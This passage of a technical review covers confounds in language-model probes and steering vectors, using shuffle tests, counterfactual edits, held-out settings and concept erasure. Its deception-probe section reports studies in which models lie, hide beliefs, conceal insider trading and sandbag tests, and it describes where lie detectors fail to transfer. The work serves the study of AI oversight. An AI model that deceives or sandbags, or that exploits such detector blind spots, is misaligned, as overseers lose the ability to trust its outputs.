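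Chaibub Neto also proves a result that connects the test to older statistics. Take the covariance between a feature and the label, which measures how much they vary together, and subtract the average covariance after shuffling within settings. The difference equals the partial covariance, which measures how the two vary together apart from the setting. The collection with 90% and 10% of its texts in hospitals shows how this works:

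- With the real labels, the covariance with the label is 0.25 on the fear axis and 0.60 on the hospital axis.
- With shuffled labels, the averages are 0.16 and 0.60.
- The differences are 0.09 and 0.

All of the hospital axis's relation to the label came from the setting, along with nearly two thirds of the fear axis's.

The AUROC after shuffling measures how well a probe can predict the labels from the setting alone, not how much the original probe relied on the setting. A probe trained on shuffled labels can use only the setting, whereas the original probe may have relied mostly on emotion. Spisak adds that the test can give too many false positives, and that it requires repeated retraining and categorical confounds.

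Laubrock used the same kind of shuffle, within groups of texts on one topic, to check the authorship probes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) describes another common control, which gives every word a random label and measures how well a probe can learn those labels. Subtracting that result from the probe's real score corrects for what the probe could achieve by memorising words. It does not correct for the effect of setting, because the random labels have no connection to settings such as hospitals or weddings.

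### Changing only the confound

The most direct way to learn whether a score responds to a confound is to change the confound and leave the concept alone. Klein did this with four pairings:

- In restaurant reviews, the concept was whether the service was good, and the confound was whether the food was.
- In short biographies, the concept was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the confound was gender.
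- In Amazon product reviews, the concept was negative sentiment, and the confound was either negation or first-person wording, the two pairings mentioned earlier.

For each pairing, Klein built training sets in which the confound matched the concept 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. At 50% the two are unrelated. Klein averaged the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, both trained as assistants, over each text at seven layers. Klein then used these averages to build 70 probes per pairing with the difference of averages, logistic regression and partial least squares, a method that lies between the other two. None of the probes used labels for the confound.

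People had already written edited versions of the restaurant reviews. A language model edited the other texts. It swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in the biographies, and replaced phrases in the Amazon reviews, such as "doesn't work" with "fails". Two language models then compared each original with its edited version. Klein kept a pair only if both models rated the concept as unchanged and detected no other major change. This left 41% of the edits to food sentiment and 93% of the edits to gender, with the Amazon edits in between.

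Any rewriting may move a score a little, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. These typically moved the scores by 1 to 6% of the gap between the two classes.

The main measure, which we call sensitivity, is the average change in the score when an edit flips the confound, divided by the average gap in score between texts with and without the concept. It is positive if the score moves in the direction the training data linked to the confound. A sensitivity of 0 means no net change, and 1 means that changing the confound moves the score as much as changing the concept does. For the invented fear component, moving a character from a wedding to a hospital raises the score by 8 and changing joy to fear raises it by 2, so the sensitivity is 4.

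### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

With a 90% match in training, the best service probe on Qwen's activations had an AUROC of 0.966. Nine probes were statistically equivalent to the best, and their sensitivity to food ranged from 0.54 to 0.83. Even for the least sensitive of the nine, rewriting only what a reviewer said about the food moved the service score more than halfway to the opposite class. On Gemma's activations, the sensitivity of equivalent probes ranged from 0.25 to 0.63.

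The table gives the sensitivity of a slightly wider group, all the probes within 0.01 AUROC of the best. The last two columns show the results when a researcher uses separate development texts to pick one probe from the 90% training sets.

| Concept and confound | Model | Range after training with 90% match | Range after training with 50% match | Probe with best ordinary AUROC | Probe with best AUROC on reversed pairings |
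|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.46 to 0.89 | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| | Gemma | 0.26 to 0.72 | −0.10 to 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.09 to 0.42 | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| | Gemma | 0.09 to 0.33 | −0.08 to 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Sentiment, negation | Qwen | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | Gemma | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
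| Sentiment, first person | Qwen | 0.11 to 0.25 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| | Gemma | 0.05 to 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The occupation probes show most clearly that accuracy is a poor guide to sensitivity. On Qwen's activations, 65 of the 70 probes were equivalent to the best, with an AUROC close to 0.998, yet some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others. Klein also found that more accurate probes were not consistently less sensitive. Among probes with an AUROC within 0.05 of the best, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the pairing and model.

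Testing whether a score responds to the concept also fails to show whether it follows the setting. When an edit changed what a reviewer said about the service, the score from every near-best service probe moved by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between classes, about as much as it should. The same probes' sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89 across models and training samples. By analogy, a rise in a fear score when a character becomes frightened is no evidence that the score is unaffected by a hospital setting.

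Balanced training removed most of the effect. With a 50% match, sensitivity stayed within 0.08 of zero in every case except the service probes, where it reached 0.28 on Qwen's activations and −0.10 on Gemma's. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. For the balanced service probes on Qwen's activations, the median net change was 0.07, but the median absolute change was 0.25. For placebo edits, the median absolute change was 0.06, though these edits were smaller than the human rewrites of the restaurant reviews.

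Klein attributes some of the remaining sensitivity to overlap between the concepts' directions. The directions for good service and good food had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, so a vector for one partly detects the other even if the training data are perfectly balanced, as in the earlier example where a hospital adds (1, 3). When Klein increased the overlap between the two directions in a simulation with balanced training data, the sensitivity of ordinary probes rose by about 0.85, while their AUROC changed by at most 0.03.

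Choosing the probe with the best AUROC on reversed pairings lowered sensitivity in every case where the usual choice had a substantial problem. Ordinary AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average. The method takes little effort because it needs confound labels for the development texts but no edited texts. It only partly solves the problem, since the service probe it selected on Qwen's activations still had a sensitivity of 0.54. Sensitivity fell further when the candidates included probes with the confound's direction erased. Choosing the near-best probe with the smallest leak was less reliable and raised the sensitivity to negation from 0.04 to about 0.07.

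The figures depend on the quality of the edits. People had labelled both versions of the restaurant reviews, and by those labels 94% of the pairs that passed the filter were correct, compared with 83% before filtering. The negation edits were less accurate. Two other language models checked samples that had passed the filter and rated 12 to 22% of them as wrong, often because the new wording had weakened the opinion. The small sensitivities for negation are therefore imprecise, but bad edits are unlikely to explain the large ones for food.

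Moderate correlations were less of a problem in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 sentences with known sentiment and subject area, and varied how often positive sentiment went with science. Probes trained on the activations of two small models matched the true labels equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, and less well at higher correlations. They suggest that, with a suitable method, correlations may matter little until they are nearly perfect.

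Klein's 70% match corresponds to a correlation of 0.4, below the point where those probes deteriorated. Sensitivity at that correlation was at most 0.14 for occupation and both Amazon pairings, which agrees fairly well with Klein's result, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.54 for service and food on Qwen's activations. A correlation that is safe for one pair of concepts may be unsafe for another, particularly if the concepts in the pair have similar directions. The measures also differ, because a score can match the labels well and still respond noticeably to an edit.

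### From food and pronouns to scenes

Food sentiment, gender, negation and first-person wording are not settings, but the argument about accuracy applies to any confound, and so do the measures that need only labels. A researcher with setting tags could compute the leak, the AUROC on reversed pairings and the division of variance for a fear probe without editing any stories. There is no obvious reason why a skewed training set would make a probe respond to first-person wording but not to hospitals. The effect could be larger for settings, because changing the setting alters many more words than changing pronouns. It could also be smaller, because food and service sentiment are unusually similar, and fear and hospitals may have less in common.

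Klein's confounds have two values each, while a collection of stories may have dozens of settings, so the reversed pairings need a broader definition. One option is to find the more common emotion for each setting in the training texts and test on stories with the same setting but the other emotion. All these measures miss settings that nobody has labelled, which is one reason to also test on settings absent from training.

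Scenes cause the most trouble in editing. In a further experiment, Klein replaced mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people in online comments with mentions of Christians or straight people. Both judges accepted only 13% of these edits, mostly because changing the group changed the comment's claim, so Klein left the experiment out of the main results. Many changes of scene would have the same problem. For example, an editor cannot simply move a story about a patient awaiting a biopsy result to a wedding, because the hospital is part of the reason for the patient's fear.

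Stories in which a woman notices a man who has been stalking her are better candidates, because this can happen in a hospital lobby or at a wedding reception. Readers would still need to rate her fear in both versions, since a crowd of friends might make the wedding feel safer. The placebo edit also has to be larger, because swapping a few synonyms changes much less of the story than replacing the furniture, the bystanders and the sounds. Moving her from the lobby to the hospital car park would take a similar amount of rewriting. If that changes the fear score as much as moving her to the wedding does, the result is not evidence that the score responds to the difference between hospitals and weddings.

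## Testing on settings absent from training

It is hard to edit a text so that a frightened character moves from a hospital to a wedding without changing the fear. A researcher can avoid such edits by leaving whole settings out of the training texts and testing the probe on those settings. This can also reveal that the probe relies on unlabelled details, because a new setting changes the vocabulary and the bystanders along with the location.

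### Random and held-out splits

The procedure is:

1. Sort the texts by setting.
2. Set aside every text from one setting and train the probe on the rest. Choose the layer and any other options without using the texts set aside.
3. Test the probe on the missing setting, which must contain texts with both labels.
4. Repeat with each setting in turn and average the results.
5. For comparison, divide the same texts at random into training and test sets of the same sizes, and train and test again.

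As in topic-aware probing, a much higher score with the random split suggests that the probe relied on something specific to the training settings.

The random split hides this reliance because its test stories come from the same settings as the training stories, with the same imbalance. A larger random test set would have the same problem and would only make the AUROC estimate more precise. In the earlier worked example, the faulty difference of averages had a slightly higher AUROC than the correct vector on the skewed collection, 0.94 against 0.92, but only 0.71 within a single setting. New stories set in offices, half of them fearful, would also give 0.71, because the office adds the same amount to every story's score and so does not change their ranking.

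Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024), in *Dive into the Chasm*, measured the gap for four tasks and eight models, using arguments on eight controversial topics such as gun control and nuclear energy. One task was to classify each argument as for, against or neutral. The average score for this task was 11.0 points out of 100 lower on new topics than on a random split. The drop was 4.5 points for classifying names, and only 1.2 and 0.5 for two grammatical tasks. The small drops for grammar suggest that holding out topics does not by itself lower every score.

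The choice of split also affected which model scored best. With the random split, BART scored highest of the eight models at judging arguments (60.8), but two others overtook it on new topics. Llama-2, a much larger model with 13 billion parameters that was not among the eight, outscored BART with the random split (66.8) but scored about the same on new topics (44.2, against 44.4 for BART).

A confound may not account for all of the 11 points. Arguments for gun control have little in common with arguments for nuclear energy, so "for" is a looser category than "noun". New topics also contain new words. In the name task, 49% of the test names did not appear in the training texts when the topics were new, compared with 35% in the random split.

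### New topics that resemble old ones

A held-out setting is a weak test if it closely resembles a training setting. Suppose the new fear stories take place in ambulances, which resemble hospitals and so add (0, 2) to the activation, while the new joy stories take place at banquets, which add nothing. The faulty vector then has an AUROC above 0.99, which is higher than it had with the random split.

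In *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) use the term "topic leakage" for cases where test topics unintentionally share information with training topics that have different names. They studied programs that judge whether two pieces of fan fiction have the same author. Each story's topic label was the film, book or series it borrowed from. One random split of the topics put *X-Men: Evolution* in the training texts and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test texts. The average vectors of these two topics had a cosine similarity of 0.971.

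Their remedy is to build a smaller dataset from dissimilar topics:

1. Use a separate language model to turn each text into a vector, and average the vectors for each topic.
2. Start with the topic that is least similar, on average, to all the others.
3. Compare every remaining topic with the topics already chosen, and multiply its average similarity by its highest similarity. The highest similarity matters because a topic may have one near-twin and little in common with the rest.
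4. Add the topic with the lowest product, and repeat until the dataset has the desired number of topics. Discard the others.

With 70 topics, scores were only slightly lower than with random selections of the same size. A classifier that Sawatphol and colleagues restricted to content words dropped from 0.874 to 0.852, where 1 is perfect. Its score of 0.852 suggests that plenty of topic information remained useful. The most similar pairs of training and test topics still had cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.87.

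The effect on rankings was clearer. For five methods tested on ten splits of each dataset, the correlation between rankings on different splits averaged 0.92 with 70 dissimilar topics and 0.86 across five random selections of topics. In the random selections, which of two methods ranked first depended on the topics selected. The correlation was only 0.84 with 100 dissimilar topics, so the benefit depends on how many topics are kept. A stable ranking could also be wrong if the same shortcut works in every split.

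### Deception probes on new datasets

Probes for deception especially need to work on unfamiliar texts, because they are meant to catch lies that nobody has collected yet. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two simple datasets. One paired plain factual statements with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the other contained responses to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic behaviour by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging).

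The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 despite the large change of setting. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe detected 95 to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later found an error in how the released code set this threshold. In their replication, correcting the error lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. The correction does not affect the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

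In a summary for general readers, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that the probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception rather than an intention to deceive. An honest answer about a fraud trial might therefore trigger it, much as a happy story set in a hospital might trigger a faulty fear probe.

Later tests gave less encouraging results. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the same kind of honest and deceptive instructions, using Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten deception datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. When they trained and tested a probe within each dataset, it reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the within-dataset results alone would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

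Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, factual statements, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the set of factual statements for only 2.5%. Adding facts about more subjects would therefore have improved these probes little. They conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive. But the instruction was the only difference between the two training groups, so the probes could also have captured some other effect of its wording.

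In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained the language model itself, instead of a linear probe, to say whether it had lied. Their examples came from 12 situations that lead models to lie, such as pressure to protect a company's image. Gemma 3 models trained on half of these situations had an AUROC of 0.95 on that half and about 0.70 to 0.75 on the other. The result on the new situations was barely better than asking the model without this training. Combining more datasets in training did not help with unseen situations.

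One exception was a detector trained on false claims of being unable to draw pictures with text characters, which also worked well on models that played chess badly on purpose. Both involve a pretended inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lies did, which is what one would expect from topic leakage.

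The weakest results come from an independent test of five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used three of the datasets from the 2025 work: role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. On new examples from the same dataset, the probes' average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across 30 transfers to a different dataset, the average was 0.468. Probes trained on role-playing ranked sandbagging responses mostly in reverse, with an AUROC of 0.157 to 0.273. The smaller models only processed responses written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so these findings do not contradict the larger model's results.

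### What can cause a drop

Role-playing and sandbagging differ in format as well as setting. The role-playing responses are free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions. In a follow-up, the same researcher therefore replaced each sandbagging response with one fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer.

In Llama-3.2-3B, using a fixed sentence raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428 for a probe that averaged activations over the whole response, but lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385 for a probe that used only the last four tokens. The transfer result thus depends heavily on format and on which tokens the probe uses. Format alone does not explain the reversal, though, because the fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning.

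The sandbagging data have a topic confound too. Most of the deceptive answers were to questions about hazardous knowledge, and most of the honest ones were to general questions. Predicting the label only from which of the two tests a question came from gave an AUROC of 0.946. Probes trained and tested within this dataset scored 0.99 to 1.00, even in the 1-billion-parameter model. They could have scored nearly as well just by recognising hazardous subjects, though nobody has shown that they did this.

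A third possibility is that "deceptive" means different things in the two datasets. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested an extreme case. They told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person and then gave it true and false statements to make. They labelled the true statements as lies because these went against what the user expected. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A score below 0.5 is unsurprising because false statements counted as honest in training, while true ones counted as honest in the test.

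The same problem is less obvious in ordinary datasets. When a model playing a company spokesperson denies a product fault, it may be lying, or it may just be saying what the character would say. A second round of checking changed about 25% of the labels in Hopkins and colleagues' data. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. If a model has merely learned to give a false answer by reflex, a lie detector is right not to flag it.

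To reduce this doubt, they trained 13 new models that stated the hidden belief in their written reasoning before denying it. Three detectors that used activations or word probabilities still had median accuracies of only 0.50 to 0.65 on these models, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had only been instructed to lie, with lies and honest answers weighted equally. Doubtful labels are therefore unlikely to explain every failure.

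Whether a probe transfers also depends on the layer it is trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these probes were nearly perfect on such statements from the fourth layer on. But between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, and they handled both kinds well only in the middle layers. A researcher who chose the earliest layer with a high score would therefore have seen the probe fail on negated statements, even though a probe from a later layer would have succeeded.

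To find out which difference causes a drop, a researcher has to change one at a time. The same trained probe can serve for all three of these tests:

| What changes | What stays the same | What a drop would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Setting or topic | Format and definition of a lie | Reliance on the setting, or unfamiliar vocabulary |
| Format | Topic, answer and definition of a lie | Reliance on the format |
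| Definition of a lie, applied to the same texts | Every text and its score | Labels that name different things |

The last test is to relabel the test texts under the training definition and recompute the AUROC, which requires no new activations. If the AUROC recovers, the probe was consistent and the earlier drop came from inconsistent labels.

Poor transfer also does not show that the model lacks a shared direction for deception or truth. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on a single dataset often failed on others, but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so one direction can work across all of them. Because the joint probe was trained on every dataset, this result does not show that it would work on a new kind of lie.

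### Choosing components by reading their examples

If a usable direction exists, it may be possible to find it without labels from the new setting. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this with principal components. They trained probes on role-playing responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging. Their method works as follows:

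1. Compute the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations.
2. For each component, find the eight examples that score highest on it and the eight that score lowest.
3. Have a language model read these examples and describe the contrast between them.
4. Have it rate, from 1 to 10, how likely the contrast is to help detect deception elsewhere, with low ratings for local wording and other surface cues.
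5. Do the rating twice and keep the components that get the top rating both times. No component scored above 6, so this meant two sixes, which 19 components achieved.
6. Train a new probe on the role-playing data, using only those components.

For comparison, Yoo and Skapars also chose components using labels from the new dataset. Starting with none, they added one component at a time, each time picking the one that most improved the AUROC on that dataset, and stopped at 8 to 15 components. This gives an upper limit, but it isn't a practical method because the labels would not normally be available.

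| AUROC | Reports about insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, 19 components chosen by reading | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen with new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset itself, first 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the third dataset, the ordinary probe reached 0.874, and choosing components made little difference. The 19 components with the most variance did far worse on the reports about insider trading, so using fewer components does not explain the gain there. For sandbagging, reading the examples recovered only a quarter of the possible improvement. The experiment covers just one model and one training dataset.

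Of the five components the ordinary probe relied on most, only one got the top rating. Judging by their descriptions, the others mostly reflected explicit uses of "no" or a forceful style. A further component contrasted language about medical leave with language about work projects, a difference of setting, and the language model rated this component 3 out of 10. The search that used new labels had still selected it for two of the datasets, so a component that looks like a confound can evidently help, at least in combination with others.

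Several of the top-rated components contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. Liars often deny or deflect, but honest people also deny things. The improvement might therefore come from denials that occur in both the role-playing and the insider-trading data, in which case it would not carry over to detailed lies.

### When both datasets share a confound

Good transfer is evidence against confounds that differ between the training and test data, but not against those they share. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained each probe on a small model's lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. The AUROC was 1 in all six cases. But every prompt that asked for a lie began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest prompt was a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have detected the template, and proposes training on the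 fiction game and testing on a bluffing game.

A stricter comparison puts honest and deceptive answers after the same prompt. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* with 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the original data, the true answers followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant and the false ones followed an instruction to play the character, so the instruction alone predicted the label perfectly. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed both answers after the instruction to play the character and scored the same probes again.

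They added another test in which the true answer breaks an instruction. The model must say what 7 + 6 is, in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]". These are some of the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Original data | Both answers after the same instruction | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
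| Role-playing scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe, described below | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A probe that had used only the instruction would have fallen to about 0.5 in the second column. The actual scores of 0.438 and 0.328 are lower, which suggests that something else also affected the probes. After the flat-earther's instruction, a true answer is out of character, so it is less likely than a false one and follows the instruction less closely. Probes that associate truth with likely or obedient answers will therefore tend to rank true answers below false ones. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt kept its score but failed the last test almost completely, so matching the prompts had removed one confound and left another.

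For the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added training questions on which the model was told to answer incorrectly, so that truth no longer coincided with obedience. As they point out, this probe could be expected to pass a test of the same kind. Its score of 0.976 on the test with the characters is better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters. Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed this test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instruction.

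A test can even use the same reply for every example. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. They therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama-3.3-70B, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials.

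Directions built from models playing deceptive and honest characters had ranked lies fairly well across several datasets, but they did no better than random directions on the identical replies in Llama and Qwen. Al Zami and colleagues had more success with a direction for knowledge, which they built from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denials. This direction separated lies from honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth.

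The identical replies still followed different questions, so topic could have played a part. A text classifier could also distinguish the two groups of training questions 95% of the time. To rule out the text, Al Zami and colleagues ran the same transcripts through the original Llama and Mistral models and through versions trained to know a user's gender and deny knowing it. If a direction separates the lies only in the trained versions, the text cannot be the reason. In the trained Llama, the knowledge direction scored a few hundredths above the range for random directions, and in the trained Mistral it stayed within that range.

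## Removing the setting from a finished vector

A researcher may find that a fear vector also responds to hospitals but be unable to collect new stories. Several methods try to remove the setting mathematically, either from the vector or from the activations used to compute it. They differ mainly in whether they require a setting label for every text, a set of neutral texts, or texts about other concepts.

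In the invented collection from earlier, 90% of the fear texts and 10% of the joy texts are set in hospitals. Fear adds (1, 0) to an activation and a hospital adds (0, 3), so the faulty difference of averages is (1, 2.4). A perfect repair would return (1, 0) or a multiple of it.

### Subtracting each setting's average

With a setting label for every text, the simplest repair is to subtract the setting's average activation, mₖ, before comparing fear with joy:

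h′ = h − mₖ

The hospital average is (0.9, 3), since nine in ten hospital texts are fearful, and the wedding average is (0.1, 0). Subtracting each setting's average from its texts puts frightened patients at (0.1, 0), relieved patients at (−0.9, 0), terrified grooms at (0.9, 0) and happy brides at (−0.1, 0). The difference between the averages of the fearful and non-fearful texts is now (0.36, 0), which points along the fear axis. It is short because the setting averages contained some fear, but a larger steering strength can make up for that.

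Comparing the labels inside each of the K settings and averaging the results avoids the shrinkage:

v = (1/K) Σ (average fear text in setting k − average joy text in setting k)

This gives (1, 0). In the earlier notation, each difference equals c + iₖ. The interactions iₖ average to zero, so the method also works when the effect of fear varies somewhat between settings.

Both versions, however, depend on the few stories that break the usual pairing of label and setting. With 250 stories per label, only 25 joyful stories take place in hospitals and only 25 fearful ones at weddings. The second formula gives these stories half of the total weight, so its result has almost three times the noise variance of the plain difference. With a 99/1 skew, it has about 25 times the variance of the plain difference.

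### Projecting out a setting direction

Another option is to find a direction for the setting and delete whatever part of the vector lies along it. If u is the setting direction, scaled to length 1, then

v′ = v − (u · v) u

The result depends on how the researcher finds the setting direction u. Subtracting the wedding average from the hospital average gives (0.8, 3), which points partly towards fear because most hospital texts are fearful. Projecting this direction out of the vector (1, 2.4) leaves (0.34, −0.09). This raises the cosine with the fear axis from 0.38 to 0.97, but a hospital setting lowers the score by 80% as much as fear raises it.

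Comparing only texts with the same label avoids this problem. Subtracting the vector for frightened wedding guests from the vector for frightened patients gives (0, 3), and the same comparison among joyful texts gives the same result. Projecting that direction out of the finished vector leaves exactly (1, 0). The table shows the scores in units of fear's own effect.

| | Original vector | After projecting out (0.8, 3) | After projecting out (0, 3) |
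|---|---|---|---|
| Terrified groom | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Frightened patient | 8.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Relieved patient | 7.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Happy bride | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the setting's direction is estimated without holding the label fixed, projecting it out leaves the frightened patient scoring barely higher than the bride. Klein instead estimated the confound's direction within each label. On Qwen's activations, projecting out that direction lowered the occupation probe's sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.07 at equal accuracy.

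### Erasing the setting from the activations

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, edit the activations instead of the vector. Their formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

Here m is the average of all activations. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part along the setting direction, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Afterwards every setting has the same average activation. Belrose and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when no linear classifier can predict the setting better than a constant guess. LEACE changes the activations the least of all linear edits that achieve this.

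They tested it on short biographies by erasing gender from BERT's activations. A classifier's accuracy at identifying each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that helps explain why such a gap can survive. When two labels are correlated with two settings, a linear score that distinguishes the labels can't both have the same average in each setting and be unaffected by setting among texts with the same label. Fear is more common in hospitals, so a good fear score should be higher there on average. Equalizing the averages lowers the scores of hospital texts by the difference in how often fear occurs between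 the settings, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This is the −0.8 in the table, and a fear score fitted after LEACE has the same fault.

Their remedy is to erase only the differences between settings within each label, which requires texts for every combination of label and setting. They tested it on images, not text. In one collection of chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, a skew close to the invented one. After ordinary LEACE, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The new version left about as much information about the tube as ordinary LEACE did, but recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers for the diagnosis had lost.

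Both guarantees apply only to the texts used for fitting, and only to linear classifiers. On new texts, some of the setting remains. The amount grows with the ratio of dimensions to texts, which is high for a few hundred stories in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Erased activations are also a risky source of steering vectors. In the example, erasing within labels removes the hospital's effect completely, but the difference of averages afterwards is (1, 1.2). This is because the edit stays close to the original activations by setting the hospital coordinate to the value predicted from the fear coordinate. This doesn't hurt a classifier, but steering with (1, 1.2) adds 0.4 times the hospital's effect along with the fear. Projecting the setting out of the vector itself is safer for steering.

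SPLICE has the same problem to a greater degree. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents it as a way to erase one property while exactly preserving the covariance between the activations and the target label. With two labels, the difference of averages is proportional to that covariance, so SPLICE leaves the faulty vector (1, 2.4) unchanged.

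SPLICE is more useful for changing what a model does with its activations. Holstege and colleagues applied it to the last layer of Llama models to weaken stereotyped links between professions and pronouns, such as "plumber" and "he", while keeping factual ones, such as "waitress" and "she". In Llama 3 8B, a one-point rise in a profession's factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. This factor fell to 13.4 with SPLICE, 7.7 with LEACE and 3.5 with SAL, an older method that skips the rescaling. All three reduced the effect of stereotypes about equally. But in two Llama 2 models, SPLICE raised the factual effect well above its original level, so the model's behaviour changed even though the covariance was preserved. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, where many concept vectors come from.

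They also prove that methods which delete the same direction give identical predictions if a linear classifier is then retrained without a penalty on large weights (regularisation). The choice of method therefore matters most when the model stays fixed. Belrose and colleagues saw this when they erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Deleting random directions did not change the error.

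### Letting a probe choose the direction

An older approach, iterative null-space projection, relies on probes:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the setting.
2. Project the probe's weights out of every activation.
3. Repeat until a new probe can no longer predict the setting.

Kumar and colleagues showed that removing the setting this way can do more harm than good. Their argument about margins, described earlier for a concept probe, also applies to a setting probe. A probe meant to detect only the setting will usually give some weight to the concept, so the projection mixes the two.

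In the example, the Fisher direction for telling hospitals from weddings is (2.4, 12), which is tilted about 11 degrees towards the fear axis. Suppose a fear classifier uses only the first axis, so that hospitals have no effect on its score. After one round of projection, fear raises the score by 0.96 and a hospital lowers it by 0.57, so the projection has introduced the dependence on setting that it was meant to prevent.

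Kumar and colleagues tested for this by starting with clean classifiers, trained on texts that all had the same value of the confound. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. One task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the confound. Null-space projection did not harm the classifier when negation and contradiction were uncorrelated, but at every other level of correlation it reduced accuracy to chance. In two tasks with tweets, where the confounds were the writer's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

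Stopping the removal early is not a reliable solution. Kumar and colleagues used a synthetic task in which the confound matched the label 80% of the time. In the round when accuracy first dropped, changing the confound in a text moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began. They found similar failures in adversarial training, the approach used earlier to hide topics from a network that identified writers' first languages.

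Some researchers remove a concept from a model's activations and, if the model then performs worse, conclude that it was using the concept. These results also weaken that common inference, because the clean classifiers performed worse after the removal even though they had never used the concept.

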